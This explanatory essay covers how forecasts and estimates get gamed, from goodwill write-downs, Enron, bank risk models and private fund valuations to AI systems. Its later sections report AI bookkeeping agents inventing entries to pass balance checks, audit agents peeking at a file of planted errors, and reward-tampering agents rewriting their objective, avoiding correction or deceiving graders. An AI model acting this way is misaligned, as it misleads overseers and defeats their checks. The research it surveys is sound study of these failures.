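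### Do managers who avoid a write-down know something?

The FASB expected managers to use these estimates to tell investors what they privately knew about future cash flows. Agency theory, which studies conflicts of interest between managers and owners, predicts that managers will use the estimates to benefit themselves. Ramanna and Watts tested both ideas on companies whose equity had a higher book value than market value at the end of two consecutive years, which suggested that their goodwill had lost value. They found 124 such cases between 2003 and 2006, and in 69% of them the company recorded no goodwill loss in the second year.

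If those managers had good news that the market didn't have, we would expect them to have shown their confidence in other ways, such as by buying shares. If they were protecting themselves, we would expect them to have more often had something to lose from a write-down.

| Characteristic | No write-down | Write-down |
|---|---|---|
| The company or its insiders were net buyers of its shares | 42% | 39% |
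| Annual report used more "achievement" words than a similar firm's | 57% | 54% |
| Annual report was very hard to read | 78% | 59% |
| Average share return over the next year | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Loan terms probably depended on profit or net worth | 78% | 63% |
| Chief executive received a cash bonus | 57% | 39% |
| Shares traded on an exchange with accounting-based listing rules | 51% | 53% |

Only the differences in readability, loan terms and bonuses were statistically significant. Ramanna and Watts had expected managers with good news to write clearly, so the readability result counts against the private-information hypothesis. The results for loan terms and bonuses support agency theory, but they were significant only at the lenient 10% level and held in only some of the regressions that included other factors.

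The chief executive's time in office was the most consistent sign of self-interest. Long-serving chief executives, who were more likely to have made the acquisition themselves, took smaller write-downs in every regression. So did companies with more hard-to-value assets, which gave them more room for judgement.

*Goodwill Non-Impairments* (Chambers and Finger, 2011) explains the reasoning behind a larger study of companies that narrowly missed making a profit. If some companies skip write-downs to avoid reporting a loss, unusually few companies with small losses should have taken one. Across 16,913 annual results, the number that had was 48.8% lower than expected. Large write-downs push earnings far below zero anyway, so the result depends on how well the expected number accounts for that.

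More recent work is less critical of managers. Laurion, Robinson and Tice (2025), in *When is the lack of a goodwill impairment informative?*, argue that comparing companies with and without write-downs can hide private information, because some companies write goodwill down unnecessarily and then recover. Their later returns look like those of companies that were right not to write it down.

Laurion and colleagues instead checked whether market value rose back above book value within a year. It did for 47% of the companies that had avoided a write-down, compared with 35% of similar companies that had no goodwill to test. Recovery was more common at companies with a large audit firm, more analysts and more institutional investors. Share prices also rose, on average, when companies trading below book value reported no write-down.

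The 12-point gap suggests that a decision not to write goodwill down carries some information, although companies that make acquisitions may differ from others in ways the comparison did not account for. More than half of the companies still did not recover within the year. It may therefore be that some managers had good reasons but the average decision gave investors little information, which is compatible with Ramanna and Watts's findings.

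Potepa and Thomas (2023), in *Goodwill impairment after M&A*, followed 893 large acquisitions and used a statistical model to identify 349 that were likely to need a write-down. Only 15% of those 349 had one in the first year. By the third year, 35% had taken one, and another 30% had improved enough that the model no longer predicted one. (The paper's abstract gives the sum, 65%, as the share that took write-downs.) Another 15% stayed at risk throughout without a write-down, and the rest moved in or out of the at-risk group.

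Potepa and Thomas conclude that most companies comply and few behave opportunistically, but they fitted their model to what companies did. They acknowledge that if every company delayed its write-downs, the model would predict the delay and count them all as compliant.

### Accounting conservatism

If the acquired business had risen in value to 650, its owner would have reported no gain. If the value falls to 400, the owner reports a loss of 100 and can't reverse it if the business recovers. This is an example of *accounting conservatism*, the practice of demanding stronger evidence for a gain than for a loss.

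Accounting conservatism resembles the pessimism that keeps a learned policy away from uncertain actions. Managers usually gain more from overstating profit than from understating it, so requiring strict evidence for gains offsets their bias. Lenders also have more reason to worry about losses, since they don't share in a company's gains.

Critics object that conservatism hides information. A shareholder who sells too cheaply because the accounts left out a likely gain has also been misled. Caution in one year can inflate profit in a later one. If a bank sets aside 30 for bad loans and loses only 20, it can add the other 10 to profit in a year when its managers need it. A new chief executive may write off too much at once, blame the previous one, and report better results afterwards. The International Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules for much of the world outside the United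 States, removed prudence from its guiding principles in 2010. It restored the word in 2018 but defined it as caution under uncertainty, without generally requiring gains and losses to be treated differently.

The goodwill test is conservative in principle, but the losses it records depend on forecasts that are as hard to verify as any gain. Writing goodwill off on a fixed schedule would avoid this problem. At 15 a year, goodwill of 150 would be gone in ten years whatever managers forecast, but investors would lose any information they now get from the test. The FASB spent four years reconsidering the rules and, as Laurion and colleagues recount, gave up in 2022 without reaching a consensus.

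### Enron

In 1992 the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission allowed Enron, a Houston energy company, to use *mark-to-market accounting* for its natural gas contracts. When Enron signed a long contract, it could immediately report the present value of all the profit it expected to earn over the contract's life.

Suppose a company signs a contract that it expects to earn a profit of 10 a year for twenty years. Under ordinary accounting, it reports 10 in the first year. Under mark-to-market accounting, with a discount rate of 8%, it reports 98 on the day it signs. The following year, the same contract adds only about 8, because the remaining profits are a year closer. To report 98 again, the company must sign another contract of about the same size or raise its forecast for the old one.

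Enron could use market prices for gas to be delivered within a few years, but for later years it relied on its own price forecasts. It rewarded its dealmakers partly on the estimated value of the deals they signed. The estimate had become the objective, because a contract could raise profit and bonuses long before anyone knew whether it would make money.

Enron later applied the same approach to businesses that had no market. In July 2000 it announced a twenty-year agreement with Blockbuster, a chain of video rental shops, to deliver films over the internet. The service never got beyond a small trial. Enron nevertheless put its share of the business into a joint venture and sold most of the cash that share was supposed to generate to a Canadian bank for about $115 million. It reported profits of $53 million from this in the last quarter of 2000 and another $58 million in the first quarter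 of 2001, even though it and Blockbuster ended their agreement that March.

Enron had in effect guaranteed the bank's money, so the bank had little reason to care whether people would pay for the films. Its payment was therefore weak evidence that the forecast was reasonable, although it looked independent.

Enron was allowed to book expected profits and to be somewhat optimistic about gas prices, but not to hide the terms of a deal from auditors and investors. A former finance executive in its broadband division later pleaded guilty to falsifying the company's books. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after investors learned of much larger losses and debts that it had kept off its accounts.

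### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks also use forecasts to decide how much *capital* they need, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the international Basel rules, a bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight* and must hold capital of at least 8% of the total. In the standardised approach, regulators set the weights, for example 100% for a loan to an unrated company. Since the late 2000s, regulators have let many large banks estimate the chance of default with their own models. A formula in the rules turns the estimate into a risk weight.

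For example, a bank might hold a €100 million loan with two and a half years left to run, on which it would lose 45% in a default. If the bank estimates a 1% chance of default within a year, the formula gives a risk weight of 92% and requires €7.4 million of capital. Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point, to 0.5%, reduces the risk weight to 70% and the required capital by about a quarter, to €5.6 million.

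In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (working paper 2016, published 2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied how German banks used this freedom. The banks began using their own models in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, so for a time some loans came under the models while others still had standardised weights. The researchers could therefore compare the two approaches during the same period, which matters because the financial crisis would have raised defaults under either.

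The banks' estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than other loans, but higher rates of default and loss. They also carried higher interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier. With an honest modelling error, the banks would have charged lower interest rates too. The published version adds that banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more.

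In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, agreed on an *output floor*. When fully in force, it stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The European Union is phasing it in, with a floor of 55% in 2026 and the full 72.5% from 2030. Britain's version starts in January 2027.

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standardised approach and €50 billion under its own models. Its minimum capital would be €4 billion without a floor, €4.4 billion with the EU's 2026 floor, and €5.8 billion once the full floor applies. After a bank reaches the floor, lowering its own risk estimates no longer reduces its minimum capital. The drawback is that replacing a risky loan with a safer one that has the same standardised weight doesn't reduce it either.

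### How long does an AI server last?

A dispute over how long AI servers will stay useful now affects the reported profits of some of the world's largest companies. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which accountants call *depreciation*. A longer expected life means a smaller charge each year, although the company has paid the same cash.

The choice matters most while spending is growing. Suppose a company starts buying $60 billion of servers every year:

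| Year | Charge with a six-year life | Charge with a three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 3 | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 6 | $60 billion | $60 billion |

Over the first three years, the longer life adds $60 billion to reported profit before tax. By the sixth year, the two charges are equal. However, if the servers last only three years, the company that assumed six will also have to write off their remaining cost when it scraps them.

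The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

Companies have disagreed about how long their servers will last. At the start of 2025, Meta raised its estimate for many of its servers from five years to five and a half, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its own from six years to five. 李 reports in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？* that Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development. Both changes were public and allowed by accounting rules.

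Evidence from data centres suggests that the chips last physically. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that cloud companies have retired older AI chips about seven to nine years after launch, for reasons other than failure. Those figures can overstate time in service, because a chip bought two years after launch and retired nine years after launch has served for only seven. On one research cluster, operators replaced fewer than 1% of the chips per year.

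A chip that still works may also earn less than it used to. Zeoli argues that chips earn most of their money early, so equal yearly charges overstate profits now even if six years is the right life. If a $40,000 chip earned half of its lifetime income in its first two years, matching its cost to its income would mean charging $20,000 over those two years. Equal charges over six years would total only $13,333 in the same two years.

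Rajgopal likewise treats whether old chips still work and whether the investment earns enough as separate questions, and wants companies to publish enough information to test both. A company knows when it bought and retired each group of chips. If it published those dates, investors could check its forecasts, which they can rarely do with the forecasts behind goodwill.

### AI agents that keep the books

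In 2025, the New York company Penrose released AccountingBench, a test of whether AI agents can do bookkeeping. It gave language models a year of financial records from a real software company and asked them to complete its accounts month by month. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month, the best models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Later they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, because mistakes carried over from each month to the next.

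Some of the errors came from attempts to satisfy a check. Suppose the bank shows a balance of 10,000 and the books show 9,400. A careful bookkeeper would look for the cause of the 600 difference, but an agent can simply record it as "miscellaneous income", which makes the balances agree and overstates profit by 600. Penrose reported that models sometimes forced the books to balance with entries that had no proper basis.

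Later tests have used much stronger models, but they mostly measure accuracy and don't count invented entries. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks set at imaginary companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. Each model tried every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts.

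Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that most had failed through poor reasoning. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. That looks like an error rather than an invention, but it too produced an entry that the documents didn't support.

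A test that grades only the final number can miss such problems. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asks agents to find figures in scanned financial records. Its grader checked only the result, so it passed four of Grok's answers that relied on figures found nowhere in the material Grok had retrieved. The answers were correct, so Grok may have remembered the figures or worked them out. *FinBalance* (2026) makes invention easier to spot by asking models to name the supporting documents for every entry. An entry for 600 of miscellaneous income would need a document to back it up.

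Language models seem to favour honesty when asked about it directly. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, had people and language models play a finance chief deciding whether to end a biased reporting policy. Investors knew about the bias and corrected for it, so a sudden switch to accurate figures could mislead them for a while. The models still preferred truthful reporting more strongly than the people did. However, advice on a dilemma is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it has to clear a failed check, because the agent may never treat adding the extra entry as an ethical question.

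Agents can also work as auditors. On the simulated audits in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned 93.6% of the available credit on average but fully passed only 54.7% of the tasks. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) measured audit mistakes in money instead. They planted errors in the tax records of imaginary Brazilian companies, then charged each auditor the expected fine for each error it missed and 250 reais for each false alarm. Their first round went wrong because the agents could open a file that revealed the kinds of error planted, and did so in most of the runs checked.

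In a later round, Theodoro and Theodoro added an agent to a conventional program that checks records against fixed rules. Across 60 companies, the agent found nine more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. On average, the combination cost slightly less than the rules alone, though the difference could be due to chance. It cost more for 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed. Theodoro and Theodoro treat these results as exploratory, and calculate that the agent's extra findings are worthwhile only if investigating a false alarm costs less than about 581 reais.

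## Investment funds paid on their own valuations

Forecasts can determine almost everything that a fund with unlisted assets reports, whereas they determine only part of a company's profit. Private equity funds buy whole businesses, and private credit funds make loans to businesses. These holdings have no market price, so the fund's manager estimates each one's value, usually every quarter. The sum of these estimates, minus the fund's debts, is the net asset value (NAV).

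In a traditional private equity fund, investors such as pension funds commit money for ten years or more. The manager buys companies, sells them and passes the cash on to the investors. Net asset value (NAV) matters during the fund's life, but by the end the investors can add up the cash they received.

An *evergreen fund* has no end date. Investors buy in and cash out at net asset value (NAV), and some managers charge a fee on any rise in NAV, including gains on assets they haven't sold. In those funds, the estimated NAV determines the reported return, the fund's price and part of the manager's pay. PitchBook's *Evergreen Funds* (2026) counts about 500 evergreen funds in the United States, nearly 100 of which opened in the first eleven months of 2025.

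### A 25% gain on the day of purchase

An investor who wants to leave a traditional fund early can sell their stake to someone else. These sales are known as *secondaries*, and the price is usually below the stake's share of NAV.

Suppose an evergreen fund pays 80 for a stake with a reported net asset value of 100, then values it at 100 on its own books. The fund records a gain of 20, or 25%, on the first day. If the manager takes 12.5% of gains, the fee is 2.5, although the stake hasn't yet produced any cash. If the stake eventually brings in only 80, the manager may have to make up the loss before earning another performance fee, but can usually keep the 2.5.

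Each stake gives this gain only once, so the fund has to keep buying to repeat it, much as Enron had to keep signing contracts. Suppose the fund starts with 100 in cash and spends it all on stakes at a 20% discount, which makes its NAV 125. New investors then put in another 125 and own half the fund. The manager spends their money at the same discount, on stakes with a reported NAV of 156. The fund's NAV rises from 250 to 281, so every investor sees a gain of 12.5%, even if no company in the portfolio has become more valuable.

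If the stakes are worth what the fund paid for them, the fund is worth 225 and each half 112.5. The new investors paid 125 for their half, so they have lost 12.5 to the earlier investors. An investor who cashes out at an inflated NAV likewise takes money from those who stay.

Institutional Investor, a finance magazine, obtained figures for purchases that the $2 billion Hamilton Lane Private Assets Fund completed on 30 June 2023:

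| Stake in | Price paid | Value reported that day | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advent International | $23.9 million | $29.4 million | 23% |
| Arrowhead Capital | $3.7 million | $4.4 million | 20% |
| GoldPoint Mezzanine | $4.1 million | $5.2 million | 27% |

The fund reported gains of $12.8 million on all the secondary stakes it had owned for three months or less. A Hamilton Lane spokesman replied that the record date for these purchases was several quarters before the closing date, and that the stakes could have gained or lost value in between.

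Evan Clark, an analyst at the EDHEC business school's private-assets institute, told a conference in January 2026 that 40% to 50% of evergreen funds' assets were going into secondaries, according to the Luxembourg magazine Delano.

### Why accounting rules allow it

Fair value is meant to be a sale price, so a stake that has just sold for 80 would seem to be worth 80. But US accounting rules make an exception for stakes in funds, known as the *practical expedient*. The holder may report its share of the fund's NAV without estimating what the stake itself would sell for, provided the fund values its own assets at fair value. The exception doesn't apply if the holder will probably sell the stake at a different price. (Institutional Investor dates the rule to 2015, but the FASB introduced it in 2009 and in 2015 changed how holders disclose such stakes.)

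The exception exists because an investor with a small stake in a fund often knows too little about the fund's companies to value them. It also lets two investors with identical stakes report the same value, whatever each paid. In *Financial Sponsors*, the business valuation firm Mercer Capital calls this logic perfectly sensible.

The fund would usually face a stricter rule if it bought an unlisted company directly. If it paid a fair market price of 80 and then valued the company with a model, it would have to *calibrate* the model, which means adjusting its assumptions until it gives 80 on the day of purchase. The fund therefore couldn't report a gain of 20 that day. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Fair value considerations for private credit providers and their investors*, calibration also ties the model to current market conditions and shows whether it has left something out.

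### What the discount pays for

Hamilton Lane's *Understanding Secondary Valuations in Evergreen Funds* (2026) sets out the case for carrying the stake at 100. The seller accepts a discount in return for cash, certainty and freedom to rearrange a portfolio, so the price reflects the seller's needs more than the companies' value. The price may also be based on an old valuation. If NAV was 90 when the two sides agreed on 80, and had risen to 100 by the time the sale closed, only 10 of the buyer's gain of 20 came from the discount. Hamilton Lane adds that one investor's sale doesn't change the value of the fund for everyone else, and that the fund's manager often doesn't learn the price.

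Jeffrey Hooke, a finance lecturer at Johns Hopkins University who used to work in private equity, rejects this. He told Institutional Investor that nobody would pay 85 for something worth 100. In his view, the highest bid is the best evidence of the stake's value because the seller has offered it to many buyers. He thinks every other investor in the fund should use that bid to value their own stake.

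Hooke's argument is strongest for an evergreen fund that might need to sell. A stake is no easier to sell after the fund buys it, so the fund would probably have to offer a similar discount. A fund that can wait for the companies to pay out has a better claim to the discount, but it earns the money over several years. Clark made the same point about timing, and Delano adds that the delay doesn't make the returns illusory.

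Buyers' later returns provide some evidence on both views. Nadauld, Sensoy and colleagues (2016), in *The Liquidity Cost of Private Equity Investments*, studied sales that a leading broker arranged between 2006 and 2014. The average price was 13.8% below NAV, or about 9% below for funds four to nine years old, the most common type. Relative to the stock market over the same periods, buyers earned about five percentage points a year more than sellers, or three points for those funds.

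Buyers of the most common type of stake beat the stock market by 1.3% a year, or about 7% over five years. They would have gained nothing from the discount if reported NAVs had been too high by its full amount. If NAVs had been right, a stake bought for 91 and worth 100 should have put its buyer about 10% ahead of the market in total. On this rough calculation, most of the discount turned into a real gain, but slowly, and some of it never did.

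By contrast, buyers of stakes in funds at least ten years old got large discounts but did no better against the market than the sellers had. Nadauld and colleagues infer that the best companies had already left these funds and that buyers needed the discount to earn an acceptable return. Carrying one of these stakes at full NAV on the first day is therefore harder to justify.

The accounting could also distort the study's own results, because a buyer who marks a stake up to NAV soon after purchase shows a large paper return. The researchers therefore dropped 243 sales made within a year of the fund's end or its last available NAV. Buyers looked even more successful in an earlier draft that included such sales.

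### Do managers inflate values when raising money?

A traditional fund's NAV can also affect its manager's income, because managers usually start raising their next fund while the current one still holds most of its companies. New investors therefore have to judge the manager partly on the manager's own estimates.

A small change in assumptions can make a large difference to the value of a fund's stake. Suppose a fund owns a company with annual earnings of 10 and debts of 60. If similar companies sell for ten times their earnings, the business is worth 100 and the fund's stake is worth 40 after debt. At a multiple of 11, the business is worth 110 and the stake 50, so a 10% higher multiple raises the stake's value by 25%.

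*How Fair are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, 2013) found that fund valuations rose while managers were raising their next fund and gradually fell back afterwards. Returns reported during fundraising were a poor guide to the fund's final result. At other times, valuations were usually conservative. Fortune's *Private equity's fundraising spin* (2013) reports that, on average, interim valuations in the study understated later payments to investors by 35%. A manager could therefore raise valuations for fundraising and still report less than investors eventually received.

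Managers may choose to raise money when their companies are doing well, so a peak during fundraising doesn't prove manipulation. Duke University's *Private Equity Valuation Management During Fundraising* (2022) tries to separate the two explanations by looking at multiples and company earnings. Both were inflated during fundraising at funds whose managers had weak reputations, which fits manipulation better than good timing.

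Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, asked whether inflating values works. They studied 2,071 funds and looked for a fall in returns after fundraising, which should occur when a fund sells assets for less than its inflated NAV. If a firm never raised another fund, they assumed that it had tried near the end of the current fund's life. Among buyout funds, which buy control of established companies, the fall came entirely from funds whose managers failed to raise another. Managers who exaggerated values were less likely to raise another fund, while the best-performing funds probably reported values that were too low.

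Brown and colleagues explain this by asking what investors can detect:

- If investors caught every exaggeration, no manager would exaggerate.
- If they caught none, every manager would exaggerate, and investors would mark everyone down.
- If they catch some, a manager with a failing fund has little to lose by trying. A successful manager has a reason to report low values, because a later piece of bad luck might otherwise look like an old exaggeration coming to light.

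The evidence fits the last case best. Professional investors also put real effort into checking funds. Brown and colleagues cite a survey of more than 200 of them, who spent an average of 16 to 26 days examining each fund they invested in. Over 90% calculated the manager's past performance themselves, and 30% independently estimated the value of the unsold companies.

These results don't show that exaggeration causes fundraising to fail, because weak managers would have struggled anyway and some might have done worse with honest figures. In a summary of the published version, Brown and colleagues say only that overstating returns has not been a winning strategy on average. They also criticise earlier studies for using statistical methods that can falsely indicate manipulation.

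Their reassurance applies less well to evergreen funds. A pension fund that distrusts a manager's NAV can make its own estimate and refuse to join the next fund. Someone with savings in an evergreen fund is less likely to have the staff or information to do this. Even an investor who spots an inflated NAV can't buy in at a lower price. Existing investors who spot it have a reason to leave early, while the fund still pays out at that price. Funds limit these withdrawals, which Hamilton Lane's fund caps at 5% of its assets each quarter.

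### Comparing valuations with sale prices

When a fund sells a company, anyone with the records can compare the sale price with the manager's earlier estimates. Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev made this comparison for American buyout and venture capital investments in *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*. Companies whose valuations had stayed unchanged for long periods, or had often been cut, tended to do worse later than other companies. Companies with the largest reported gains tended to have lower returns afterwards.

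An investor can therefore improve on the latest valuation by looking at its history. A manager may have sound reasons for leaving a company at 100 for two years, but on average an unchanged valuation is a bad sign. We would expect the lower returns after large gains if high valuations contain favourable errors, which is why shrinkage pulls these valuations towards the average. The lower returns may also reflect deliberate exaggeration, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the pattern alone.

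Funds can run the same comparison on their own methods, a practice they call back-testing. *Summary of SEC roundtable on private markets*, by AIMA, a trade body for investment managers, lists back-testing among the subjects panellists discussed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

Back-testing can mislead because managers choose what to sell. Suppose a fund values ten companies at 100 each. It sells five for 110 each and keeps the other five, which are actually worth 70 each. The sales suggest that the manager's values are too low, but the portfolio valued at 1,000 was worth only 900. Private equity firms now hold more than 30,000 unsold companies, according to Bain consultancy figures cited in Almazora (2026), *SEC probes private equity continuation vehicles amid surge in deals*.

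### When the manager is both seller and buyer

A manager can move an unsold company into a *continuation vehicle*, a new fund run by the same manager. Investors in the old fund can either take cash, which new investors supply, or move into the new one. Sales led by managers, most of which use these vehicles, grew from $70 billion in 2024 to $106 billion in 2025.

The manager acts for both the old fund, which benefits from a high price, and the new one, which benefits from a low price. The manager could personally gain from either, because a high price improves the old fund's record and may trigger a performance fee there, while a low price leaves more room for gains, and fees, in the new fund.

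Mercer Capital argues that a discount in a continuation vehicle deal deserves more attention than a discount on an ordinary secondary stake. When one investor sells a stake, the fund keeps its companies, and the discount may only reflect how hard the stake is to sell. A continuation vehicle buys the companies themselves, so a discount may mean that an outside buyer disagrees with the manager's estimate of their value.

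Almazora reports that Mercer, a consultancy unrelated to Mercer Capital, examined about 150 of these deals from 2021 to 2025. About 59% closed below NAV, 40% at NAV and 1% above it, with an average discount of about 8%. Mercer regards this as evidence that pricing is more disciplined than critics suggest. However, a sale at NAV is weak evidence that the NAV was right if the same manager produced the NAV and negotiated the price.

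In about 15% of the deals, the buyer paid part of the price later, which can make returns look better. If a buyer agrees to pay 80 for assets with a NAV of 100 but pays only 40 at first, a gain of 20 is 25% of the full price but 50% of the cash spent so far.

In June 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that SEC enforcement staff were investigating continuation vehicles, including how managers value the assets and what they tell investors. An investigation doesn't establish wrongdoing. An earlier SEC rule would have required managers to get an independent opinion on the price of these deals, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2024.

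### What the SEC asked for in 2026

On 28 September 2026, the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, and its director of investment management, Brian Daly, issued a statement on valuing private assets. It focuses on private credit, which grew from about $170 billion to $270 billion in registered funds between December 2020 and December 2025. These figures come from WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026), a law firm's client guide.

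According to WilmerHale, the statement creates no new duties. It reminds funds that fair value should reflect the return that buyers currently demand for a loan's risks, including the risk of being unable to sell it. Funds should also regularly compare their models' results with market evidence, such as similar deals and secondary-market prices.

That advice supports part of Hooke's argument, since it treats secondary prices as evidence that a valuer should consider. But the statement leaves the accounting exception in place, so an evergreen fund can still buy a stake for 80 and report it at 100. WilmerHale interprets the statement to mean that funds should be ready to show both that they have a valuation process and why its results are reasonable. The firm also expects more enforcement, though predicting this may help it sell its services.

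McDermott's *SEC action acts as valuation processes reminder for credit funds*, another law firm's account, describes an earlier settlement involving an adviser that sold loans to its own funds at prices that did not follow the market. If a loan's market value has fallen to 95 and the fund still pays 100, the fund's investors lose 5 to the seller. After SEC examiners raised the problem, the adviser repaid its funds about $5 million plus interest.

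### Daily prices and AI

Some funds now publish a price every day but rarely reconsider every assumption behind it. In a survey of 95 American fund groups by the accounting firm Deloitte, 48% updated their private credit values daily for changes in market data such as interest rates (Randall, 2026, *Private market valuation practices under pressure as AI use surges*). Only 4% also reviewed the borrower's expected cash flows and the valuation method every day, while 39% did so only once a quarter. If a borrower loses its biggest customer in the second week of a quarter, the daily price may not reflect the loss for more than two months, and investors can trade at that price in the meantime.

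AI could make full reviews cheaper. In the same survey, 77% of fund groups said they had started using AI or increased their use of it in the past year, up from 35% in 2025. Most uses so far were clerical, and Deloitte found that people still made the judgements. Among the groups using AI, 58% used it to draft valuation memos and other documents, 40% to check quality, and 40% to extract data.

A drafting tool can still affect a valuation. A manager who wants a value of 100 could ask it for a memo supporting 3% growth, then 3.5%, then 4%, and keep the most persuasive memo. The survey gives no evidence that managers do this, but few funds could check. Only 7% of those using AI in valuation kept logs of its output or another audit trail, and 39% of all the fund groups had no formal controls on AI.

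## When the agent can influence whoever makes the forecast

Most of the optimisers discussed so far could only look for errors that an estimator already contained, but an agent that can influence the estimator can create new ones. For example, a fund manager can keep asking for memos until an auditor is convinced, which changes the auditor's mind without changing the valuation model.

Suppose a homeowner pays a builder according to a surveyor's estimate of how long a new roof will last. The builder could raise the estimate without improving the roof. They could change a formula in the surveyor's spreadsheet, which alters the estimator. They could paint over a crack before the survey, which alters what the estimator observes. Or they could assure the surveyor that cracks like this never spread, which persuades the judge.

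### Rewriting the objective

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent would gain by interfering with the process that computes its reward. In their main example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but the reward function initially and mistakenly favours rocks, for example by giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The user corrects the mistake if the robot passes by. The robot can also step on tiles that change the two numbers.

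Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. An ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything, for a reward of 3. If it left the numbers alone, it could get at most 2.

One remedy is for the agent to score every future plan with the reward function it has now:

ordinary agent: sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

present-objective agent: sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Here Sₜ is the state at a future time t, Θₜ is the reward function at that time, and Θₖ is the current one. Under the current function, collecting everything is worth 2 − 1 = 1, whatever the tiles show later. Collecting only the rocks is worth 2, so the agent gains nothing by changing the numbers.

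The agent may still have an incentive to stop people from changing its reward function. If the user corrects the robot's reward function, the robot will later collect the diamond, which its current function scores at −1. A robot that predicts this avoids the user and collects rocks.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present objective will guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, and it may waste effort moving rocks into the goal area and later taking them out.

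These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people can see the function, the agent might change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

Another approach treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants. A robot designed this way goes to the user as soon as it can. It still has a motive to get more information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user forcefully. It might also ignore genuine corrections if its designers made wrong assumptions about how people give them.

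Scoring plans with the present objective doesn't stop an agent from fooling its sensors. If the reward function counts diamonds through a camera, the agent can gain by showing the camera a picture of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs its own solution. The agent could instead score the state of the world that it infers from all its evidence, but the score would then depend on the accuracy of its world model.

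### Making people easier to predict

A forecaster can also become more accurate by changing what it forecasts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of a recommender system judged by how well it predicts users' clicks. Its designers want it to learn what users like, but its recommendations can also change what they like. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is this kind of change, caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour.

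Suppose a news site has 1,000 readers. Half read about many subjects, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 60% of the time. The other half read only about football, and the system predicts their clicks correctly 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is 75%. If the recommendations turn 100 of the varied readers into football readers, accuracy rises to 78%, although the system is no better at predicting either type. Checking the forecasts against real clicks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the forecasts have become more accurate.

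A system that trains only on the next click gains nothing from changing its users, because the benefit comes later. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent, and warns that a change in training can reveal it. For example, a company might run ten versions of the system for a month and keep the most accurate. Even if each version trained only on the next click, this selection would favour any version that happened to narrow its users' tastes.

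### An agent that aims for a high grade

Many proposed AI systems have an actor that suggests plans and a grader that estimates how good each plan is. Some AI safety researchers argue that this design is a mistake if the actor's only aim is a high grade.

Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. A good plan might produce a million. If another plan would produce none but mislead the grader into predicting a billion, the actor will choose that one. Better training doesn't help, because an actor that has learned its task perfectly chooses plans only by their grade.

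These researchers would prefer an agent that wants diamonds and uses estimates as a tool. Such an agent could foresee that searching every possible plan for the highest estimate would probably turn up a plan it overrates. It would then have a reason to search less widely, which an actor that wants only a high grade would lack.

Critics reply that giving an agent exactly the right aim may be just as hard. An agent whose aim differs slightly from making diamonds will pursue that aim instead, and what its designers consider a trick may be a clever solution by the agent's own standard. So designers have to compare the risk of a fooled grader with the risk of a wrong aim.

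The critics also point out that people could improve the grader as the actor improves, or let it examine why the actor expects a high grade, which might expose a plan chosen to deceive. Having the actor consider only a few plans is less reassuring, because the process that produces those plans may itself favour ones that fool the grader.

The argument is about what an agent aims for, and training with a grader doesn't determine that. An agent that earned high grades in training may have learned to seek grades or to do the work well. The argument applies most directly to systems that search for the highest score each time they run, as best-of-N sampling does.

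### Models that judge their own work

The grader is now often a language model, and models tend to favour their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from everyday work at Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for employees. A model that overrates its own work may therefore submit something a human reviewer would reject.

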